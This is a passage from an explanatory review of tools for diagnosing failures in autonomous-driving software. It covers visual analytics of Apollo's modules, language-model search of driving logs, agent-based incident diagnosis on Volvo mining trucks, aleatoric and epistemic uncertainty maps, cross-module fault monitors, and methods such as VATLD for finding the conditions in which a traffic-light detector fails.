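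One reviewer complained that the display lacked map data, which the researchers said was hard to obtain for business and legal reasons. Another wanted "vehicle" split into cars, trucks and SUVs, but the exported data had no finer labels. Reviewers also asked for each object's speed relative to the car and a way to replay a saved case.

### Module scores without the modules' contents

*Visual Evaluation for Autonomous Driving* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier tool from the same line of research. Fudan's Siming Chen was on both teams. The tool calculates a score for each of five modules and an overall score, and plots them over time beside a simulated drive. An analyst can look up the factors behind a score and change those factors' priorities.

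An engineer could tell from a dip in the prediction score when to look and which module to suspect, but not that the system expected one particular object to turn left when it actually kept straight. Sun and colleagues criticise the earlier tool for this, and their prediction display is an improvement. However, their own importance score lacks adjustable priorities. An analyst who could change the weights would soon see whether the pedestrian in the example outranks the truck only under some weightings.

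### Importance to whom?

The area of each rectangle in the perception panel represents a score that the tool calculates afterwards, using a formula for how much each object ought to matter. The planner never used this score, so the largest rectangle may not be the object that influenced the car most. The score is at best a plausible explanation of the car's behaviour. One reviewer called it a good approximation for researchers without access to a carmaker's confidential data.

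The case studies do little to test the score. In the second, the pedestrian's score rose as the pedestrian approached, and the researchers took this as a sign that the score worked as expected. But three of the score's six factors are distances, so it would tend to rise for almost anything that came closer, whether or not the planner reacted.

The researchers could have run a better check on the same data by comparing their scores with the label Apollo's planner gives each object ("ignore", "caution" or "normal"). A high-scoring object marked "ignore" would be worth investigating, because either the planner had missed a danger or the formula had overstated one. A stronger test would be to intervene by deleting the pedestrian from the perception output and seeing whether the planner still slows the car. The researchers report neither test.

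The predicted paths and the planner's decisions come from Apollo itself, so an analyst can trust them as a record of what each module produced. The analyst still needs a test to show which output caused the braking.

With an end-to-end model, the analyst could still plot speed and braking and compare successive paths, but there might be no separate modules to inspect. Importance scores calculated from a separate detector's boxes would look just as informative, even if the model had not used those boxes to drive.

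### Searching logs in ordinary language

The Fudan tool helps once somebody has picked a scene, but to learn whether an error is systematic, engineers need to find every similar scene. Newer tools let them search for scenes in plain words. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) introduces a test of such searches, with 10,000 queries over 1,000 short driving logs. Its own method, RefProg, uses a large language model to write a small program for each query from 28 building blocks, such as "turning" or "changing lanes", then runs the program on the recorded tracks of all objects.

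Davidson and colleagues grade the results out of 100 with a measure that falls when a tool picks the wrong objects, loses track of them or gets the times wrong. RefProg scored 50.1, while a baseline that returns every object of the right type scored 19.2. With tracks drawn by human annotators, RefProg reached 64.8, so the programs, not poor tracking, caused much of the error. It failed on queries about weather and lighting, for which it had no building blocks, and they consider it too slow for real use.

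The best score in a 2026 competition on this dataset was 38.5. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard, where RefProg itself scores 26.3, so the two years' scores are not comparable and do not show that tools have become worse.

*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the generated programs fail: they swap the two objects in a relationship, search for the wrong type of object, or set limits so strict that nothing matches. An engineer could easily take an empty result to mean that the event never happened. AutoMine runs each program on real logs and gives the language model a summary of the results so that it can repair the program. This raised AutoMine's score on a validation set from 31.5 to 34.0. A larger gain, from 24.0 to 31.5, came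 from more robust building blocks and from a model that inspects the camera images for details such as traffic lights.

AutoMine came third overall and first at identifying the right moments, with a balanced accuracy of 77%. That figure averages the share of matching moments a tool finds and the share of other moments it correctly rejects. If both were 77%, and 10 moments in 1,000 matched, an engineer would get about 8 of them mixed with 228 false ones. A person can sort through that list, but counting the results would greatly overstate how often an error occurs. Programs that search object tracks also cannot find a cyclist the detector missed.

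Another approach converts each recording into a written description and searches the text. *An Empirical study on LLM-based Log Retrieval for Software Engineering Metadata Management* (Sun, Jin and Staron, 2025) applied this to 1,473 recordings of 20 seconds each and tried nine queries. Fixed programs described the car's signals, and a video model described the road. The paper reports more efficient and reliable searches than with database queries. However, its sample descriptions show that the results can change with the prompt. For the same recording of a bridge, the video model described a white van ahead under one prompt and no other vehicles under another, so a search for "following a van" would find or miss that recording depending on the prompt's wording.

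### From an incident report to the faulty code

In November 2026, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, tested a more ambitious tool on Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The tool starts with a brief report from an engineer or operator and a recording of several gigabytes. Conventional software picks out unusual signals and events, and a language model condenses them into a timeline. Several AI agents then separately analyse the timeline and the truck's source code, and the tool ranks an explanation higher if more than one agent reaches it.

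The researchers used 12 past incidents for which engineers had already found a fix, and hid the fix from the agents. In 10 of them, one of the tool's top three explanations named a file that the fix had changed. A single agent with the same model and data did this in 8. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the tool and $0.94 for the single agent. With so few incidents, the difference between 10 and 8 could be due to chance.

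In one incident, a truck under a reduced speed limit sometimes drove onto a forbidden ramp edge. The software searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed, and the search switched off when the truck briefly exceeded its limit. The person who reported the incident had noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control. The single agent followed this theory in all three of its explanations. The larger tool shows a reporter's theory to only one of its agents. Another agent found the real cause, but the tool ranked it third because no other agent had agreed.

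Finding the right file was easier than explaining the failure. Two Volvo engineers compared the explanations with the known fixes. One accepted at least one explanation in 9 incidents, and the other did so in only 4. They agreed more about the timelines, which both said narrowed the search to the right area in 8 incidents, including two where neither accepted any explanation. Because both engineers already knew the answer, the timelines may have seemed clearer to them than they would to someone still searching. The timelines also depend on which events the software selects as unusual, so they may miss a cause that leaves no visible anomaly, such as a message that never arrived.

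## Maps of where a perception network is unsure

The NTSB's table of the Tempe crash lists the labels that Uber's software chose, but not how close it came to choosing others. A semantic segmentation network can provide that information for a camera image by giving every pixel a probability for each class, such as "road", "pavement" or "cyclist". The usual display colours each pixel by its most probable class. Engineers can use the same probabilities to make an uncertainty map, in which a bright pixel means that no class was clearly the most probable.

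A single set of probabilities does not show whether the uncertainty is aleatoric (from an ambiguous image) or epistemic (from a gap in the training data). Researchers need extra outputs or extra runs of the network to separate the two.

### Learned noise and random dropout

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, made a separate map for each kind. For aleatoric uncertainty, they gave the network a second output, σ, which estimates the noise at each pixel. The method is easiest to follow when the network estimates distances. For each pixel, training tries to minimise this penalty:

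error² ÷ (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

Suppose the network's distance estimates are usually off by 2 m on a certain kind of pixel. The penalty is 2.0 if σ is 1 m, 1.2 if σ is 2 m and 1.5 if σ is 4 m. It is lowest when σ matches the usual error, so the network learns where its errors tend to be large without needing labels for them. When the network predicts classes instead of distances, the method adds the learned noise to the raw class scores before converting them into probabilities.

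To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Kendall and Gal used dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Kendall and Gal left it on and ran each image through the network 50 times, so each pass used a slightly different network. The passes tend to agree where the training data was enough to determine the answer and to differ where it wasn't.

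On CamVid, a small set of street images, the aleatoric map was brightest along object edges and far from the camera. In one image the network failed to label a footpath, and only the epistemic map showed more uncertainty there.

When Kendall and Gal trained the network on four times as many street images, the epistemic measure fell from 1.96 to 1.36 (in thousandths), while the aleatoric measure rose only slightly, from 0.106 to 0.111. When they tested the street network on indoor photographs, the epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, to 11.8, and the aleatoric measure more than doubled, to 0.264. They concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar images, which fits their results for distance estimates but not these results for labels. A bright patch on an aleatoric map can therefore be a sign of unfamiliar input.

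The repeated passes are also slow. The network took 150 ms per image, and 50 passes often took 50 times as long, or about 7.5 seconds. At the Uber car's speed, a car travels about 150 m in that time.

### Doubt within each network and disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points. It can replace the dropout passes, and the same formulas apply. Each member m gives a pixel a set of class probabilities p_m, and p̄ is their average over all M members. Entropy, H, measures how evenly probability is spread across the classes. It is 0 bits if one class has all the probability and 1 bit for a 50/50 split between two classes.

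- **Entropy of the average prediction:** H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(c) log₂ p̄(c), summed over the classes c. This is the total uncertainty.
- **Average entropy of the members:** (1/M) Σ H(p_m), summed over the members. Researchers usually treat this as aleatoric.
- **Mutual information:** the first quantity minus the second. It measures disagreement between the members, and researchers usually treat it as epistemic.

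The table applies the formulas to an ensemble of four that has to choose between "road" and "pavement".

| Pixel | Probability of "road" from each member | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

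The average prediction for pixels A, B and C is 50/50, so a map of total uncertainty would give all three the same colour. Pixel A might be a blurred kerb, for which more training images would not help. Pixel B might be an unusual surface whose class the training data did not settle, and more images of it could bring the members into agreement. Pixel D looks safe on every map, even if it is pavement and all four members are wrong.

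Published maps do not always follow these definitions. *Hyper-V2X* (Jagtap, Sadashivaiah and Festag, 2026) combines camera images from several connected vehicles into a bird's-eye-view map, which shows the road from above. A second network generates many versions of the main network's final part, and these versions form the ensemble. The paper labels the entropy of the average prediction "aleatoric". By that definition, pixel B would have a full bit of aleatoric uncertainty, although each member's own prediction for it has no uncertainty.

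The uncertainty in a predicted position can be split in the same way, using variances instead of entropies. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) uses 3 seconds of traffic movement to predict a car's path over the next 5 seconds. Each ensemble member or dropout pass produces a range of likely accelerations and turning rates, and a simple model of vehicle motion converts samples from that range into paths. The average variance within each member's paths is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between the members' average paths is the epistemic uncertainty. If one member expects the car to be 40 m ahead and another expects 44 m, each with a variance of 1 m², the aleatoric variance is 1 m², the epistemic variance is 4 m², and the total is 5 m². A display can draw that total as an ellipse around each predicted position.

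### Estimates from a single pass

*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much time repeated passes take. With one of the networks tested, a single-pass method took 54 ms per scene, an ensemble of three took 147 ms and ten dropout passes took 457 ms. The ensemble also needed 30 hours of training instead of 10.

Measuring how familiar a network's activations are can avoid the need for repeated passes. *OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues, 2025) does this for a network that divides the space around the car into half-metre cells and predicts what each contains. After training, the researchers run the training data through the network again, save the activations from just before its output, and fit a Gaussian distribution, a cloud that is densest at its centre, to the activations for each class. While the car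 is driving, a cell whose activations lie far from all the clouds gets a high epistemic uncertainty. The method depends on unfamiliar scenes producing unfamiliar activations, so the researchers designed the final layers to keep similar inputs close together and different inputs apart. The estimate added 0.03 seconds to a run of 0.42 seconds, whereas an ensemble of five took 2.11 seconds.

Evidential networks also need only one pass. They output an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability, and the less evidence there is in total, the higher the epistemic uncertainty.

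### From pixels to driving decisions

A planner has to connect the uncertainty map with what the car is about to do, because an uncertain patch of pavement hardly matters if the car is going straight on. *SUPER-AD* (2025) describes an end-to-end planner that uses a bird's-eye-view uncertainty map as guidance instead of simply excluding the uncertain areas. The paper tests the planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other road users do not react to the car, so the results cannot show how other drivers would respond if the car became more hesitant.

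*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists several other planners that estimate uncertainty about the action itself. VADv2 gives a probability to each of 4,096 possible paths, and VTGNet estimates the uncertainty of every position along a path. TransFuser++ can use its confidence in the chosen speed, which does not cover steering.

*Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (Ling, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applies the evidential method to decisions and the reasons for them. It uses BDD-OIA, a set of street images that people labelled with suitable actions (forward, stop, left or right) and 21 kinds of reason, such as "traffic light is green". For every action and reason, the model outputs two numbers, a and b. These are the parameters of a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each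 possible value is for the probability that the action or reason applies. Both numbers start at 1, which represents no evidence. Evidence for the action or reason raises a, and evidence against it raises b.

| Parameters (a, b) | Probability, a ÷ (a + b) | Model uncertainty, 2 ÷ (a + b) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (20, 20) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| (4, 1) | 0.8 | 0.4 |

For the action "forward", (2, 2) means the model has hardly any evidence either way, perhaps because the junction's layout is unusual. The pair (20, 20) means it has plenty of evidence on both sides, as it might when a light has just turned amber. An ordinary network would output 50% in both cases.

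The word "evidence" can mislead, because these numbers are network outputs, not counts of similar images in the training data. Yu and colleagues point out that the usual training method keeps rewarding larger amounts of evidence, which can make the network overconfident.

Ling and colleagues compared the models by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that it finds). The evidential version raised the F1 score for actions from 0.665 to 0.707 and for reasons from 0.452 to 0.595. The researchers then used the uncertainty to guide further training, giving more weight to images that the model got wrong or was very uncertain about, and less to extremely ambiguous ones. They also added a separate component for each action that picks out the relevant parts of the image. With both changes, the scores rose to 0.727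 for actions and 0.603 for reasons.

The gain for reasons came mostly from naming more of them. Recall rose from 40.6% to 67.3%, but precision fell from 71.2% to 60.6%, so a passenger would also see a larger share of wrong reasons. For actions, the reported precision of 26.9% is too low for an F1 score of 0.727, unless the researchers averaged the two figures differently.

These results are evidence that the model improved at its task, but not that its uncertainty is right, because Ling and colleagues did not report how often the model was wrong when its uncertainty was high. They list images with high data uncertainty among the model's weaknesses. Giving such images less weight in training could worsen this weakness. If many of them show night scenes, for example, the model would learn less about driving at night.

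### Three tests of an uncertainty map

#### Calibration

Expected calibration error has the same weakness for pixels as for detections. Yu and colleagues mapped vehicles in nuScenes, a collection of real urban drives, with two networks and several uncertainty methods. The calibration error was always below 0.01, even though the overlap between predicted and real vehicles was only 28% to 37% of their combined area. The error was probably low because most of the map contains no vehicles and the networks were rightly confident about that part.

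*VoxSAOR* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in 3D grids by calculating the measures separately for empty and occupied cells, then averaging the two. Their grid has about 2.1 million cells, so a single overall figure would mostly describe empty space.

Other measures can also disagree with calibration error. In tests by Jagtap and colleagues, their method had a better calibration error than light dropout (0.0140 against 0.0168) but a worse Brier score (0.162 against 0.142). The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth. A developer who reported only the calibration error would leave out the worse result.

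For predicted positions, the corresponding test is coverage, which is how often the car ends up inside the region drawn for it. Chugh and Dorn adjust their regions with conformal prediction, which measures how far the real positions fell from the predicted ones in separate recordings, then scales the regions to contain a chosen share, such as 95%. They found that both versions of their model could be calibrated this way. But the share is an average over all traffic. If 5% of cases were lane changes, regions that contained only 57% of the cars changing lanes and 97% of the others would still reach 95% overall.

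#### Whether the errors fall in the bright regions

The second test checks whether uncertainty is higher at pixels the network gets wrong than at those it gets right. A common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong pixel has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect map would score 1. Most of the methods that Yu and colleagues tested scored above 0.9.

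That sounds better than it is, because right pixels vastly outnumber wrong ones. To catch 95% of the wrong pixels on nuScenes, the best method also flagged 19% of the right ones. If 200 of 10,000 pixels were wrong, it would flag 190 of them and 1,862 right ones, so about one flagged pixel in eleven would be an error. Yu and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes these false alarms into account. A perfect map again scores 1 on this measure, and their methods stayed below 0.4.

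#### Setting the uncertain pixels aside

The third test removes the most uncertain pixels and measures the accuracy of the rest. Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 pixels right, and an engineer removes the 100 most uncertain. If 60 of those are wrong, accuracy rises from 90% on all the pixels to 95.6% on the remaining 900. If the map were random, about 10 of the removed pixels would be wrong and accuracy would stay at about 90%.

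Kendall and Gal found that precision rose steadily as they removed uncertain pixels. The rise was similar for the aleatoric and epistemic models, because each partly compensated for the type of uncertainty it left out. The test can therefore show that a map helps find errors, but not that the map is correctly labelled "aleatoric" or "epistemic".

A map could also do well on the second and third tests merely by outlining every object, which would probably catch many errors. Errors are concentrated where one object meets another, because objects partly hide each other there and distance estimates are least reliable. Duan and colleagues use this pattern in training. They mark a cell as ambiguous if few of its 26 neighbours have the same label, regardless of the network's confidence. Developers could check that a map does more than outline objects by separately reporting results for pixels well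 inside them.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar input

The main objection to uncertainty maps is that they can show low uncertainty where the network is badly wrong. The network may assign a high probability to the wrong class for an object it never learned, and every member of an ensemble may make the same mistake, as with pixel D.

Yu and colleagues treated motorcycles in nuScenes as unknown objects and checked whether pixels showing them had higher epistemic uncertainty than the rest of the map. With one network, the AUROC was 0.411 for dropout and 0.385 for the ensemble, both worse than guessing. Perhaps the ensemble members mostly agreed about the motorcycles but disagreed about the edges of familiar cars.

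An evidential network detected unknown objects much better after the researchers trained it to give no evidence for stand-in unknowns. In the first experiment, the stand-ins were bicycles and the unknown objects were motorcycles, which are similar. The network's AUROC was 0.929, against 0.518 for an evidential network trained without stand-ins. In a second experiment, the stand-ins were traffic cones, movable objects and motorcycles, and the unknown objects were barriers. The AUROC fell only to 0.895, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.335 to 0.215. Engineers cannot know in advance how closely an unknown object on the road will resemble the stand-ins.

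Bad weather and broken cameras are another source of unfamiliar input. Heidrich and colleagues added effects such as fog, snow, motion blur and missing cameras to nuScenes images, then checked whether a scene's average uncertainty was higher than for clean images. The AUROC was 0.80 for their familiarity measure, 0.70 for an ensemble of five, 0.63 for dropout and 0.54 for the entropy of a single network. When only the front camera was affected, their score for finding the affected region fell to 0.58. The method can often detect that something is wrong with a scene, but it is much worse at showing where.

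They also used the measure to lower the network's confidence in unfamiliar scenes. This halved the average calibration error across all the damaged images, from 0.035 with a fixed correction to 0.017, but did not make the grid more accurate.

Individual strange objects are even harder to detect. *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows a scene with clothing on the road, where an existing network predicted only a few scattered cells and gave them a low anomaly score. The paper's method compares each cell's activations and class scores with what is typical of the class the network assigned, and uses the largest mismatch as the anomaly score. The paper evaluates detection by the area under a precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect, and counts a detection as correct if it is within 0.8 m of the object. On street images with artificial objects added, the method reached 27.9, compared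 with 7.4 for plain entropy. On recordings of real anomalies, it reached only 8.0.

Even the first comparison depends on the measure, because plain entropy had a slightly higher AUROC (66.2 against 64.3, also out of 100). The method also automatically gives the lowest anomaly score in the scene to cells that the network predicts to be empty. If the network misses an object completely, the map will therefore show the space it occupies as the least anomalous part of the scene.

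### Checking sensors and modules against one another

A confident error may still conflict with the output of another part of the system. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) uses such conflicts to find faults without looking at confidence scores or at how the modules work. Its monitor tests the modules' outputs and arranges the results in a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the outputs it checks and the modules that produced them.

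A car might have a lidar detector, a camera detector and a fusion module that combines their lists of obstacles. If the lidar and combined lists contain a pedestrian but the camera list does not, the two tests that compare the camera list with the others fail, and the test that compares the lidar list with the combined list passes. Any failed test shows that there is a fault somewhere, which is called fault detection. Fault identification means locating the faulty part. The simplest version of the monitor does this by looking for the smallest set of faults that would explain the failed tests. Here that is one fault in the camera list, since the alternative would need errors in both other lists.

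The smallest explanation is not always right. The combined list depends on the lidar list, so a single false lidar detection could appear in both and make the camera seem to be at fault. Antonante and colleagues also built versions that use probabilities or learn from examples, which can account for some faults being more likely than others. They also prove limits on how many faults a monitor can identify, which depend on how much the modules' outputs overlap. With two detectors and one comparison, a failed test shows that one detector is wrong but not which one.

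The researchers tested the monitors on Apollo by recreating several realistic failures in a driving simulator. Some were more accurate than common alternatives, and they gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident. They typically ran in under 5 ms, far less time than one extra pass of the segmentation networks above.

The graph can also link outputs from successive moments. A check that an object keeps the same label would have failed repeatedly in the last seconds before the Tempe crash, even if Uber's software had been fully confident in each label.

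These monitors need outputs that can contradict each other. If fog hides a cyclist from both the camera and the lidar, neither detects an object, so the monitors find no conflict. An end-to-end model that outputs only a path gives them nothing to compare unless engineers add a second system.

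## Finding the conditions in which a traffic light detector fails

An uncertainty map shows where a network is unsure in a single image. It doesn't show what many missed objects have in common, which engineers need to know to correct a systematic bias. They could sort the errors by condition if every image had labels such as "bright red" or "in shadow", but few driving datasets have them, and nobody can label a condition they haven't thought of. *VATLD* (Gou, Zou and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for finding such conditions without labels. The Bosch team developed it over a year with four experts who test driving software, two of whom contributed to the research.

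### Thirty-two numbers for each light

The researchers cropped 10,683 traffic lights from their training images, resized them to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a variational autoencoder on them. Its encoder network compresses each picture into 32 numbers, and its decoder network rebuilds the picture from those numbers. They wanted a disentangled representation, in which each number controls one visible property, such as colour or brightness, without affecting the others.

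Training minimises the sum of four penalties:

- **Pixels:** the squared difference between the original picture and the rebuilt one.
- **Separation:** a penalty that limits how much information the 32 numbers carry and favours numbers that vary independently. The limit is tight at first and loosens during training, which encourages the network to encode the most visible properties first.
- **Colour:** a separate network, already trained to recognise the colour of a light, has to get the right answer from the rebuilt picture.
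- **Appearance:** the activations of that colour network should be similar for both pictures, which makes the rebuilt ones more realistic.

None of these penalties determines what a particular number will mean, so people have to work that out afterwards.

### How people name the properties

For each number, the tool sorts the lights by its value, divides them into bins and blends five pictures from each bin. It shows the blends side by side. If they get darker from left to right, the number probably controls darkness. The experts interpreted number 4 as darkness and found yellow lights at the low end of number 28.

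Each blend has a bar whose height shows the number of lights in the bin and whose colour shows the detector's median confidence. A grey shape behind the bars shows how the training data was distributed, so an engineer can see in one row whether the detector is weak on a property and whether training included few examples of it.

The main view is a map of tiles, each showing one typical light. Its axes are the two combinations of the 32 numbers that account for the most variation. The lights go from green on the left to red on the right, and the vertical axis mostly follows brightness. When an engineer draws a loop around tiles with low confidence, the tool ranks the 32 numbers by how well each distinguishes the lights inside the loop from the rest.

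### Bright red, yellow and dark lights

The detector was an SSD MobileNet, a fast network that proposes boxes and classifies them in one pass. Gou and colleagues used a public Bosch dataset with 10,756 labelled lights in 5,093 training images and 13,486 in 8,334 test images. They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, and counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two boxes covered together. Average precision was 0.752 for green lights, 0.599 for red and 0.560 for yellow.

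The experts found three groups with low confidence:

- **Bright red lights.** These looked clear to a person, but they were much more common in the test images than in the training images.
- **Yellow lights.** They formed a separate cluster on the map.
- **Dark lights of ambiguous colour.** Distance, shade from buildings and trees, or objects partly in the way made them hard to see. The detector had low confidence in them even though the training data contained many.

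The engineers would have learned from the scores for each colour that red was a problem, but not that the clearest red lights were among those causing it. The experts also looked at detections where the dataset had no labelled light. The confident ones included real lights that annotators had missed, and the unconfident ones included pedestrian signs and the rear lights of cars.

### Searching for a change that hides a light

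An ordinary adversarial attack makes a network fail by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice, which gives engineers little idea what to fix. Gou and colleagues changed the 32 numbers instead, so that a person could see the difference. The search has four steps:

1. Take a light that the detector finds with a confidence above 0.5, and encode it.
2. Create 512 variations by adding small random amounts to the numbers. Decode each variation and paste it back into the street scene.
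3. Run the detector on all 512 scenes, and use the scores to estimate which combination of changes lowers the confidence fastest.
4. Move the numbers in that direction in small steps until the confidence drops below 0.5. No number may move by more than two standard deviations.

The search uses only the detector's outputs, so it works even when the detector's internal state is unavailable. Starting from 7,286 lights, it found conditions in which the detector missed 6,830 of them (94%).

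The researchers also used the size of the change to calculate a robustness score. They measured the change in each number in standard deviations, averaged it over all 32 numbers, and divided by the limit of two. If a light disappears after four numbers each change by one standard deviation, its score is 4 ÷ (32 × 2), or about 0.06. A light that the search cannot hide scores 1. Scores were lowest for the dark, ambiguous lights, and the search tended to make their colour even more ambiguous.

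### What retraining gained

Gou and colleagues tried three ways of using these findings. They first generated 940 new lights, about half bright red and half yellow, by varying the relevant numbers of existing training lights. They then added half of the lights altered by the search (3,401) to the training data and kept the rest for testing. Finally, they added 1,242 altered versions of dark, ambiguous lights. For these they fixed the numbers for darkness and colour ambiguity, plus three others chosen at random, so that the search could hide the lights from the detector only by changing the remaining numbers.

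| Lights added to training | Overall | Red | Yellow | Green | Altered lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.599 | 0.560 | 0.752 | 0.368 |
| 940 bright red and yellow | 0.493 | 0.643 | 0.582 | 0.748 | Not reported |
| 3,401 altered | 0.504 | 0.600 | 0.682 | 0.732 | 0.528 |
| 3,401 altered and 1,242 dark, ambiguous | 0.518 | 0.599 | 0.758 | 0.716 | 0.564 |

The figures are average precision, and those for retrained detectors are means of five training runs. The last column shows results on the altered lights kept for testing, and the others show results on the real test images.

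The overall figure matches an average over four classes in which switched-off lights score zero: (0.752 + 0.560 + 0.599 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.478. In the last row, the whole improvement on real images comes from yellow lights, since red did not improve and green got worse. An engineer worried about missed red lights would do better with the 940 generated lights, although they produced the smallest overall gain.

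Some of these gains may be overstated. The experts chose bright red and yellow by studying the test images, and the researchers measured the improvement on the same images. The gain for yellow with the 940 lights (0.022) was also smaller than the spread between training runs (0.033). The last strategy used more data than the one before it, and no run added the same number of altered lights chosen at random, so it is hard to tell how much the experts' choice contributed.

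### Do the numbers and pictures mean what they seem to?

The 32 numbers do not each correspond to a single visible property. Number 7 helps define all three weak groups: bright red lights lie below −1.2, yellow ones between −0.75 and 0, and dark, ambiguous ones between −1 and 1. An engineer who adjusted it, thinking it controlled only the brightness of red lights, would also change their colour. People can still pick out a group by combining two numbers and looking at the pictures, as the experts did. Gou and colleagues acknowledge that linking the numbers to visible properties took elaborate displays.

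Another objection is that the generated pictures may not resemble real failures. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, warn that generated test images can introduce biases. The gains on real test images are the best evidence against this objection, since useless pictures would hardly have helped. But the 3,401 altered lights did not improve detection of red lights. The search also checks that the detector finds the original light, but not that it finds the decoder's unaltered copy. If the copy is too blurred to detect, the search will succeed at its first tiny step and record the light as extremely fragile. Pasting unaltered copies into the scenes would show how often this happens.

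The decoder also learned only from lights in the training images, so it probably cannot generate a signal half covered in snow if those images included none. VATLD works on cropped pictures, so it leaves out the street around the light.

### Errors on a city map

*Geo-Context Aware Study of Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Models and Spatial Video Data* sorts errors by place rather than by appearance. Its three driving models use dashcam video to predict whether the driver will go straight, slow or stop, turn left or turn right. A prediction counts as correct if it matches what the driver did. The researchers took 12,000 clips of 40 seconds each from the New York area, which gave about 1.44 million predictions at three per second, and matched each one to a street and a zip code. Their tool colours each zip code by accuracy or confidence, and an analyst can filter the results by weather, time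 of day and type of street.

The three models scored similarly on most types of street, but in car parks the model that uses a single video frame was less accurate than the other two, which also use earlier frames. Average scores alone could hide this difference. Images from an airport car park included moments when the driver had stopped and only one model predicted it. All three models had low confidence in tunnels.

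Most of the trips on which the models were right less than half the time were in lower Manhattan. All three models were wrong at 146 points on those trips. In one street image, stopped traffic was just starting to move at an intersection. The driver went ahead, probably expecting the queue to clear, but the models predicted "slow or stop".

Such a map is easy to overinterpret. Most of the clips came from Manhattan, so bad trips would cluster there even if the models were equally good everywhere. Colouring zip codes by accuracy, rather than plotting individual errors, corrects for this. The researchers attribute the errors in lower Manhattan to its complex traffic, tall buildings and crowds, but they don't compare it with equally busy streets elsewhere. Their finding that accuracy falls in snow is based on two clips from around the airport.

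Not every prediction counted as an error is a mistake. In one clip, a car ahead brakes and the driver keeps rolling at 5.5 mph, while all three models predict "slow or stop", which may well have been safer.

### Groups of failures found and described automatically

VATLD's method is now mostly of historical interest. It needs a new autoencoder for each type of object, and people have to interpret rows of pictures. Tools from 2025 and 2026 use large pretrained models that already connect images with words, so they can handle many types of object and describe a group of failures in a sentence. None of the papers below tests its method on VATLD's traffic lights, so there is no direct comparison of accuracy.

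*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to VATLD and shares three authors with it. It crops each missed or false detection together with its surroundings, converts the crops into numbers with a pretrained network, and looks for dense clusters. One model then generates questions about each image, a second answers them, and the first summarises the answers for the whole cluster. In a car detector, VISLIX found groups of errors at airports and around motorcycles.

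Six specialists in driver assistance and automated driving tried the tool. Two found some of its explanations superficial, and other explanations were wrong. For one group of dogs, the explanation was that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of the dog, but it had more likely found only part of each animal. One specialist also noticed a cluster of people with horses in which only 32% of the detections were correct, and which the algorithm had not marked as a group.

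Clusters can also be hard to interpret because the numbers from pretrained networks mix many properties, as number 7 did in VATLD. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) avoids this by describing the images first. A language model proposes properties such as visibility and background clutter, and tags every image with them. A search then tries combinations of tags, skipping those with fewer than ten examples. For cars and pedestrians in KITTI, a set of street images, *HiBug2* found between 2,014 and 4,808 failing groups, depending on the detector. The worst tenth of the groups overlapped by 86% on average across four detectors, so switching to another detector would probably not remove those weaknesses.

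Thousands of groups are too many to read, and the detector will appear to perform poorly on some groups with barely ten examples by chance. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of groups by testing written hypotheses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model scores how well each object fits the description, and the tool keeps the hypothesis only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

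Zhang and colleagues at Apple had three senior researchers define 21 kinds of detection failure, which annotators then matched to individual objects. For each kind, the team measured what share of a tool's ten best matches belonged to it. This share averaged 73% for their tool and 63% for HiBug2. Their tool also produced 102 groups, 74% of which corresponded to a known kind of failure, while HiBug2 produced 3,666, of which 36% did. These last two percentages are weaker evidence, because the language model that judged the matches also helped write the tool's hypotheses. The benchmark also replaces every error outside the 21 kinds with the correct answer, so it lacks the other errors a real test set would contain.

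All three teams checked whether their groups helped with retraining. Unlike Gou and colleagues, they compared the results with those from additional training that did not use the groups.

| Method and objects | Before | Extra training without the groups | Extra training with the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISLIX, people | 0.754 | 0.727 | 0.788 |
| HiBug2, cars and pedestrians | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.683 |
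| GH-ESD, bicycles | 0.272 | 0.286 | 0.336 |

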